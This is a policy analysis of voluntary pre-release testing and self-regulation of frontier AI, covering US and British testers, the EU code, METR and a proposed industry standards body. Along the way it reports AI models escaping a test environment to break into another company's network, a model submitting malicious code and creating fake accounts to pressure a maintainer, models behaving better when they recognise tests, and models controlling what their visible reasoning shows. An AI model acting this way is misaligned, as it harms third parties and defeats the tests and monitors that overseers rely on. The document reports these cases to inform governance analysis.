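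Winning government contracts is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence for it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, warns that developers that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning contracts or becoming trusted partners. The order itself sets no such penalty. Taking part also didn't protect Anthropic's government business, since the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk while its testing agreement was in force.

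There is better evidence that developers agree to testing for the sake of their reputation, because Anthropic has used the tests to defend its own. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the company pointed to the official and private testing before the launch, and it later quoted CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards. Voters also appear to value such tests. Kahn cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. Testing does less for a developer's reputation if its competitors can also say their models were tested.

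Protection of trade secrets is better understood as a condition for taking part in testing than as a reason to do so. A developer that takes part may hand over an unreleased model without its safeguards, and a thief could do far more with that than with the public version. Strong confidentiality terms reduce this risk, but a developer can avoid it entirely by not taking part.

Not all developers want to avoid a mandate. Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, with the same rules for every frontier developer. A law might require little more of such a company, which already submits to tests, but require new work from its rivals. In June, Anthropic objected to a sudden order without clear standards. The risk of arbitrary action by officials encourages a developer like this to take part in voluntary testing, and legislation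 would be an improvement on such action.

### The September accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A company that writes the commitments can keep them close to what it already does, as Fleckinger and Glachant's model of early self-regulation would predict.

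The accord set no deadlines at first. In December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls, all by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the commitments remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

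### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission about them and to assess and reduce serious risks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while others must find another way to do so.

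Signing also earns a company more trust from the Commission. When the Commission confirmed the code in 2025, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

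The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's remaining requirements. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", IT Pro reported.

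The code shows how a definite legal threat can encourage voluntary participation, although it is not a pre-market review, since signing it does not send a model to an outside tester. Meta could weigh the burden of signing against that of proving its compliance separately. An American developer deciding whether to refuse a government test has no comparable rules for judging what might happen if it does.

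### State laws

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's imposes similar duties and requires large developers to register with the state. Neither law requires a developer to wait for a government test before releasing a model.

These laws have already passed, so a developer cannot escape them by volunteering for federal tests, but it might gain if Congress overrode them. In June 2026 members of both parties released a draft that would set up a federal system and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A record of cooperation with federal testers could help developers argue that the states need not act. However, no developer appears to have given this as its reason for taking part. The states could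 also respond to a weak federal programme by passing stricter laws.

### Who remains outside?

| Developer | US testing agreement by May 2026 | EU code | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Signed | Signed |
| Google | New in 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | New in 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | New in 2026 | Safety chapter only | Signed |
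| Amazon | Not named | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Not named | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not named | Not listed | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not named | Not listed | Not among the signatories |

The companies behind the most capable public models all have testing agreements, so coverage is currently highest among the models that are probably most dangerous. The main gap is in open-weight models, many of them Chinese. CAISI can download these and test them without the developer's consent, and it has published an evaluation of DeepSeek. But it can test them this way only after release, which is too late to keep them off the market. The gap will matter more as open models improve. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model could already do what had led the government to restrict Fable 5.

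### What would make a participant leave?

A developer might stop taking part if a rival gained customers by skipping the 30-day wait, or if an unreleased model leaked from a government office. It might also stop if test results started to lead to punishment. Medical device makers largely avoided an FDA inspection programme in which a bad report could lead the agency to act against them. An AI developer that expected its tests to trigger export controls would have a similar reason to stay away.

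Pressure from one government can also end a developer's cooperation with another. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly set to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic had found the British tests useful enough to cite in June, but that evidently did not outweigh a request from its own government.

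A court ruling could give developers less to fear from refusing a test under the American programme. If a judge ruled that export controls do not cover remote access to an AI model, the government would lose the power it used against Fable 5. Congress could restore that power, and a bill to extend export controls to remote access was pending in June.

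## Can today's voluntary AI reviews find and stop a dangerous model?

Outside reviewers have found serious weaknesses in AI models, and developers have fixed some of them. But most publicly known findings came after the model's release, and no voluntary reviewer can stop a developer from releasing a model. The US government's tests are especially hard to judge, because the White House has kept the rules secret and reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing results.

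### Access, time and staff

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets good access to models, often including versions with reduced safeguards. Testers also need the finished version to measure how well the safeguards work. According to NIST, the centre can also test models after release, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

The framework the White House completed in August 2026 adds rules for handling unreleased models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would store them in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The results then apply to the product people will use, but the developer has little time to fix a serious fault without delaying the launch.

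The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Suppose a weakness takes an average of 1,000 hours of skilled work to find, and each hour is equally likely to succeed. Five testers working full time for 30 days put in about 880 hours, which gives them a 59 percent chance of finding it. If they split their time evenly between two models, the chance falls to 36 percent for each. Once the model is on sale, users who together spend 100,000 hours trying will almost certainly find the weakness.

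A review just before release also misses what a model does during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. A 30-day review of the finished product would have come too late to prevent that.

### What happens to the results

The centre used to publish evaluations, including research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies.

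The halt was not complete, because in July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, noted in a letter to the commerce secretary that the assessment found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna complained that the centre had nevertheless stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

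Some Republicans also objected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Budd argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

When the centre finds a fault in an American model, the developer decides what to do. NIST says the testing agreements support "voluntary product improvements". The Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the rules are unclear. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators asked what standards officials apply, how a company can submit technical evidence and whether it can appeal. They also asked how officials would ensure that developers with equally capable models get the same treatment.

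### The case for secrecy and the critics' reply

Even companies that take part may not have a copy of the August framework. Axios reported in September that officials shared a draft and companies sent back changes, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.

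Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

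Keeping some of this secret makes sense for security. If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models to pass them. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. The executive order classifies the government's test of hacking ability, and the Journal linked the pause in public reports to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the order does not require the whole framework to be secret, and Forlini found no clear explanation of why it is.

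Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through rules that are both secret and voluntary. The Cato Institute (2026) asked how the public could know that a model had no serious faults if nobody published the results. Smaller developers have a further complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are mostly large, so a newcomer may not know how to prepare for a review that its largest rivals helped to shape.

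The government has the better argument for keeping test tasks and methods of attack secret, but the critics are more convincing that the rules should be public. Without helping an attacker, officials could publish who reviews a model, which models qualify, how long each step takes and how a developer can challenge a decision. They could also publish results in general terms. The public finding about Kimi K3 disclosed a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it.

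The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Without such reports, outsiders can't compare what testers concluded about a model with what it later did.

### Who controls the US centre?

The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the acting director has been Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, NIST.

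In October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had, six months earlier, himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

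*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, relied on two former government officials for its account of the centre's officials reporting informally to the White House. It also found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed instead to a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from his science advisers.

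Cairncross lost his job later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*. Jay Clayton, who is director of national intelligence and also coordinates AI policy, was to run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a successor. If the October plan still stands, the three officials will report to someone new within weeks of the announcement.

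Closer ties to the White House could make the centre more effective. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, private warnings achieved little until a regulator with the power to close the plant acted. Testers who work near the president's advisers may find it easier to get a dangerous model delayed, and some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more money. But officials could also change or bury findings that embarrass the administration or a company it favours.

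The American centre gets its budget from the government, so its staff have more to fear from the officials above them than from the firms it reviews. If those officials captured the centre, they might want leniency for one developer and severity for another, or a quick approval before a summit. Europe's medical device certifiers live on manufacturers' fees, which puts them at risk of capture by firms. A reviewer captured by industry would tend to be lenient towards all its major clients.

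The remedies also differ, because a central pool for fees, like the one in Gujarat, would not help a centre that already runs on public money. Protection from arbitrary dismissal and a duty to publish results would help more. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight to be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

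There is no public evidence that officials have altered a test result. The pause in publication is the best-documented political interference so far, and it makes any other interference harder to detect.

### What British testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute has published more about individual models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 even though the institute had got past some of its safeguards. The head of the institute's team that attacks models to find their weaknesses said that day that the team had done this within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The institute called this substantial progress towards a general method for getting past the safeguards, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found one.

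The institute also ran a test in July that went wrong. Anthropic's Mythos 5, with internet access and without its cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's replays of the scenario, in which the model attacked just as often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

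Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario. Anthropic may have fixed part of the problem, but the models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 had been on the market for weeks before the July test, and there is no public evidence that the institute's findings delayed any model's release.

### METR's access to Anthropic's data

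Independent reviewers can sometimes see evidence they can't publish. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The review covered the company rather than a product awaiting release, but faster research could leave reviewers less time to examine each new model.

With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR published these conclusions on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

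Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But the company also had an interest in how the public saw its progress, and readers cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's estimate. Letting a second independent reviewer read the full version would provide some check without giving the details to competitors.

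METR was still able to criticise Anthropic publicly, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so METR's work may have had little to do with the decision.

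### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

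The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both accounts.

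Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. A developer has good reason to punish leaks of trade secrets, and one that can't protect its secrets will give reviewers less access. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious with METR if they don't know what they're allowed to share. A testing agreement could reduce that risk by naming the staff who may speak to the reviewer, listing what they may share and protecting them if they stay within those limits.

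### Why a good result can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 20. A hundred tests that it can't distinguish from real work have a 99 percent chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises 98 of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 10 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would help much less than making them more realistic, but realistic tests can affect real people, as the July incident shows.

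Testers could learn more by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

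The result also depends on how hard testers try and what tools they have. If the British team had stopped after its first few hours with Fable 5, it would have reported a less serious problem. Testers who find nothing should therefore report how many hours they spent, how skilled they were, and what software and computing power they used.

A passing result can also go out of date. After a review, a developer may retrain the model, change its safeguards or connect it to email, a web browser or a company's files. A model that may do little damage when it can only answer questions could do a great deal with access to a user's accounts. The centre's agreements allow tests after release, but the published terms don't specify which changes should trigger one.

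### Did any review lead to a fix or a delay?

Voluntary reviews have found flaws in a few documented cases. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Voluntary reviews are supposed to get flaws found and fixed in this way, but these tests took place after the product's release.

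The clearest delay before a general release involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited public access to the model after discussions with the administration, then launched it 13 days later. Nobody has published what the government's testers found, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the product safer.

| Model or product | Who found a problem | What followed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
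| ChatGPT Agent | US centre | OpenAI fixed two flaws | After release |
| Fable 5 | Amazon researchers | Export controls, an 18-day suspension and a new filter | After release |
| GPT-5.6 | Not public | Limited access for 13 days | Before general release |
| Mythos 5 | British institute | Newer models attacked less, for unclear reasons | After release |
| Kimi K3 | British and US testers | No known change | After release |

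The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for voluntary review, although it had the largest consequences. Neither the US centre nor the British institute made the finding that prompted the government to act. The government took the model off the market using a legal power that the testing agreements do not give it. That power would do little against Kimi K3, because anyone can download the model and run it without Moonshot AI's help.

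## Could an AI industry body police its own members?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body that would write safety rules for frontier developers, including themselves. They cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA can make its members obey because the law requires brokers to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' body would start without mandatory membership or government oversight.

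### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing requires highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

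The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class". At first, developers would submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier-class model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers and later create secret ones. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

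Hassabis does not say who would decide that the voluntary stage had worked. If the companies that fund the body had a say, any that disliked the review could keep delaying the move to compulsory review. Congress could set a date in advance, but that might make a poor test compulsory.

Rival leaders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems.

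The administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. People familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and developers frustrated by the government's inconsistent approach. It was unclear how the regulator would test models, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

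The developers had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight.

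The three founding companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained what it could do to a member that broke its rules. No other company is known to be involved so far. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December there was no public sign that they had.

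### One agreement with two names

The White House obtained its own promises from AI companies in September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly the same agreement, since the same six companies signed both on the same day and accounts of each describe four commitments on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The second name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed an executive order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

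Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses these controls, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the findings.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on the first deadlines with the companies in December. Stan reports that there are dates for hiring auditors and setting internal standards, and that the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. None of the five dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

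The White House announced no penalty for breaking the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering making it legally binding, but Duball writes that Trump still opposed federal legislation. In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms that think a law is unlikely will accept only commitments that cost them little.

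Each company hires its own auditor, and the agreement does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could both keep their promise even if one audit was much stricter than the other. An auditor could assess controls it had helped design, or accept a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and might gain from strict qualifications, but the agreement does leave these points undefined.

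The planned Standards Authority could help fill that gap by certifying auditors, though its members would then approve the firms that audit them. It could also assign auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so that no auditor would have to please a client to get work.

The internal safety teams will need protection too. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face's network. An outside auditor could check how often managers overruled the safety team and why, if the company let it see records of those decisions.

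### How American brokers came to regulate themselves

Congress created the SEC in 1934 to regulate the stock exchanges, but thousands of dealers traded shares outside them. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would write and enforce rules for their members under the SEC's supervision. The main one, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Act passed, wanted government action to remain a background threat, like a shotgun kept "behind the door", loaded but preferably unused.

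Dealers did not have to join, but the Act gave them a strong reason to. The association could stop its members from giving outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another, so the members together controlled who got the discounts. Suppose members sold new shares to one another at $97 and to everyone else at $100. A member could resell a share to the public at $100 and earn $3, while an outsider who had paid $100 would earn nothing.

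AI developers have no such discount to withhold. Companies that rent out computing power, such as Google, could in theory refuse to supply developers outside the Standards Authority. But competitors that agree to cut off a rival risk breaking antitrust law. The brokers could treat outsiders differently because the Maloney Act expressly allowed it.

Some brokers still did not join an association, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983, after more than 40 years of voluntary membership, Congress ended this direct regulation and required nearly all brokers that dealt with the public to join.

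Compulsory membership makes expulsion a severe penalty for a brokerage firm, because an expelled firm can no longer do most brokerage business with the public. A developer expelled from the Standards Authority, however, could keep selling its models. Brokerage firms can also appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, which gives them some protection if their competitors misuse the rules.

### The missing eighths

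NASD also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market it launched in 1971. Dealers there earned the spread, the difference between the price they would pay for a share and the higher price at which they would sell it. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar.

In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers hardly ever quoted odd eighths, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

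Newspapers reported the findings in May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in Microsoft and several other large companies began quoting odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. The dealers' costs could not have changed that quickly, so dealers had probably kept spreads wide by convention.

In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers. The SEC also censured NASD, finding that the association had failed to investigate signs of the practice and that Nasdaq dealers had too much influence over the association. This comes close to Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because NASD had repeatedly put its members' interests ahead of investors'.

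NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. It had already begun to separate its regulatory work from running Nasdaq, which it later sold. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

Two outsiders, not the association, exposed the collusion using price records that any researcher could obtain, and a public agency, the SEC, then forced the association to reform. The Standards Authority would have no such agency above it, and if it kept its members' test results and incident reports secret, outsiders would have no similar records to examine.

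A self-regulator can miss a huge fraud even when the SEC oversees it. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to NASD and then to FINRA, and neither uncovered his fraud before it collapsed in 2008. However, Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which FINRA did not regulate.

An industry body with few members would also find it harder to expel one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one with little loss of fees. If five AI developers funded a body equally, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its budget. A member that threatened to leave would have the same leverage over the body as a dominant client has over a laboratory.

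### Questions the designers have to answer

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in part by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, raises five questions about Hassabis's plan. He had answers to some of them, but they may be weaker for the private version of the body.

| Question | The difficulty | Hassabis's answer |
|---|---|---|
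| Independence | A body that lives on developers' money may favour them | Independent experts on the board |
| National security | Unreleased models and test results would attract spies | Work with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Legitimacy | Foreign governments and the public may distrust an American industry body | Build towards shared international standards |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what testers see and employ most of the experts | Compulsory review later; industry money to hire staff |
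| Measurement | Tests wear out, and models change after passing | Update the tests about every quarter; later, secret tests |

On independence, the Council proposal draws a comparison with the bond market, where issuers pay the agencies that rate them. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones, but the proposal warns of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

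They would separate defining a safe model from testing one. Only funders outside the industry would pay to write the definition, while developers would help pay for shared testing tools. That seems practical because writing a standard costs far less than running large tests. It would also stop developers from using their funding to influence what counts as a pass, although they could still pressure the testers.

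National security may be a harder problem for an industry body to solve. A body that held unreleased models from every major developer would give a foreign spy one place to steal them all from. Testers could visit each developer's premises instead, but they would depend on the developer for equipment and access. A private body would also find it harder than a government centre to use classified information.

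### An alternative from accounting

*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues against putting a federal official in charge. By Gadinis's account, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026. A president who disliked an AI regulator's findings could therefore dismiss the regulator. The White House's pause on the government testing centre's public reports partly supports this concern. The same argument weakens the case for a body under the SEC, because the president could replace the commissioners who oversee it.

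Gadinis would have an independent board write a standard and outside auditors check that each developer had followed it. The example comes from international accounting, where the profession set up a committee in 1973 to write international rules. For about 25 years the committee was what Gadinis calls "a club", and the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee's successor became separate from the industry that paid for it. Its full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but the group has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international standards.

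This is a good model for keeping politicians away from technical decisions, but it still relied on government. The SEC pushed the club to reform, and national laws required companies to follow the rules. If no government were willing to do the same for AI, developers could ignore even excellent standards from a well-designed board.

An independent standard also does not guarantee an independent auditor. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Enron's auditor approved false figures even though an independent board had written the American accounting standards. In 2002 Congress created another body to inspect auditors, and an AI scheme would need someone to do the same.

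### The cost for smaller developers

A large developer can spread the fixed costs of a review over far more sales than a small one can. Suppose taking part costs any developer $10 million a year in fees, staff and computing. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, but 10 percent for one that brings in $100 million. If large buyers insisted on the body's approval, the smaller company might have to leave the market.

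In September, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has its own interests at stake as a competitor, but the Nasdaq dealers showed that members of a self-regulatory body can cooperate at their customers' expense. The engineering society that wrote the boiler code had a similar problem when members used it against a rival's safety device.

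Exempting models below the frontier would spare most small developers the cost of review. It would do less for a company whose first very capable model crossed the threshold, because the company would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the founders. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would help, provided a small company's model still got the same tests, since it could be as dangerous as a large company's.

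The founders also have a conflict of interest in setting the threshold, because a low one would burden their smaller rivals and a high one would exempt more of their own models. Outside experts could set it without arousing as much suspicion.

### Would a mutual insurer do better?

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by AI developers, that would pay for harm their models cause. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits alone will not manage the risks, because courts are slow and most cases settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Kvist and Dattani co-founded a company that certifies and insures AI products, so they have a commercial interest in this approach.

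Sharing losses through a common fund, as the nuclear industry does through its mutual insurer, would give competing AI developers a reason to watch one another. But it would also reduce what a careless member loses. If five developers split losses equally and one of them causes $1 billion of harm, that developer loses $200 million instead of $1 billion.

Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, which saves $10 million on average. An uninsured developer would pay for the measure. An insured one would skip it, because it would save only $2 million for itself. The other four members would save $8 million between them, so they should insist on the measure. Unless the insurer can inspect its members and charge careless ones more, sharing the losses will make them less careful.

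This arrangement suits some AI losses, such as break-ins, leaked data and costly mistakes by AI agents. These may happen often enough for an insurer to learn what causes them, and a fund of this size could pay for most of them. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball.

The fund would work much less well for catastrophes. If a model did $100 billion of damage, the $10 billion fund would cover a tenth of it. Each member would lose its $2 billion whether the damage was $10 billion or $100 billion, so the fund would give members no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. An insurer would also have no history of such losses to base a premium on. The fund would have only five members, and because they use similar methods, one weakness could cause losses at several of them at once.

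Developers may also hesitate to open their files to the insurer, since its other owners are their closest competitors. Independent investigators could examine an incident and share only the safety lessons. That would protect trade secrets, but the other members would have to trust the investigators' judgement on whether a competitor had been careless.

The insurer's influence would also depend on what the law makes developers pay. If victims cannot prove what harmed them, or a legislature protects developers from lawsuits, the fund has fewer claims to cover and its members have less reason to police one another. Developers could agree by contract to compensate victims even when no court would order it, but they would need a reason to do so.
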